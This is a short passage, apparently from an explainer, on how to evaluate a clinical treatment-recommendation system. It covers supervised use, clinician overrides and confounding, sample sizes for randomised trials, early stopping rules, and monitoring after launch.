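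Supervised use tests the policy and clinician together on real patients. It can reveal that staff follow bad advice under time pressure, ignore good advice after too many alerts or wait for a recommendation before acting. Zhao asks researchers to record how the system presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they override it. Overrides may protect patients during the study, but they also mean a good result doesn't establish that the policy is safe on its own. Comparing patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those whose clinicians rejected it would bring back confounding, since clinicians may reject advice for the frailest patients.

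A randomised trial removes that problem by letting chance decide which patients' clinicians receive the advice. Frailty, the appearance of the skin and everything else nobody recorded will then be similar in both groups, except for chance differences. A trial with about 1,250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the five extra deaths per 100 patients in the frailty example. Detecting a rise in mortality from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 patients in each group, so a trial that is too small can also miss harm. Like any evaluation, a trial can detect harm only in the outcomes it measures. It also needs rules for stopping early if patients in one group do worse.

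Even a successful trial tests only one version of the system in particular hospitals. Patients, staff and standards of care change, and clinicians may learn to anticipate the system's advice. Zhao therefore recommends tracking doses, overrides and outcomes in each patient group after launch, and reviewing or withdrawing the system if these change substantially.
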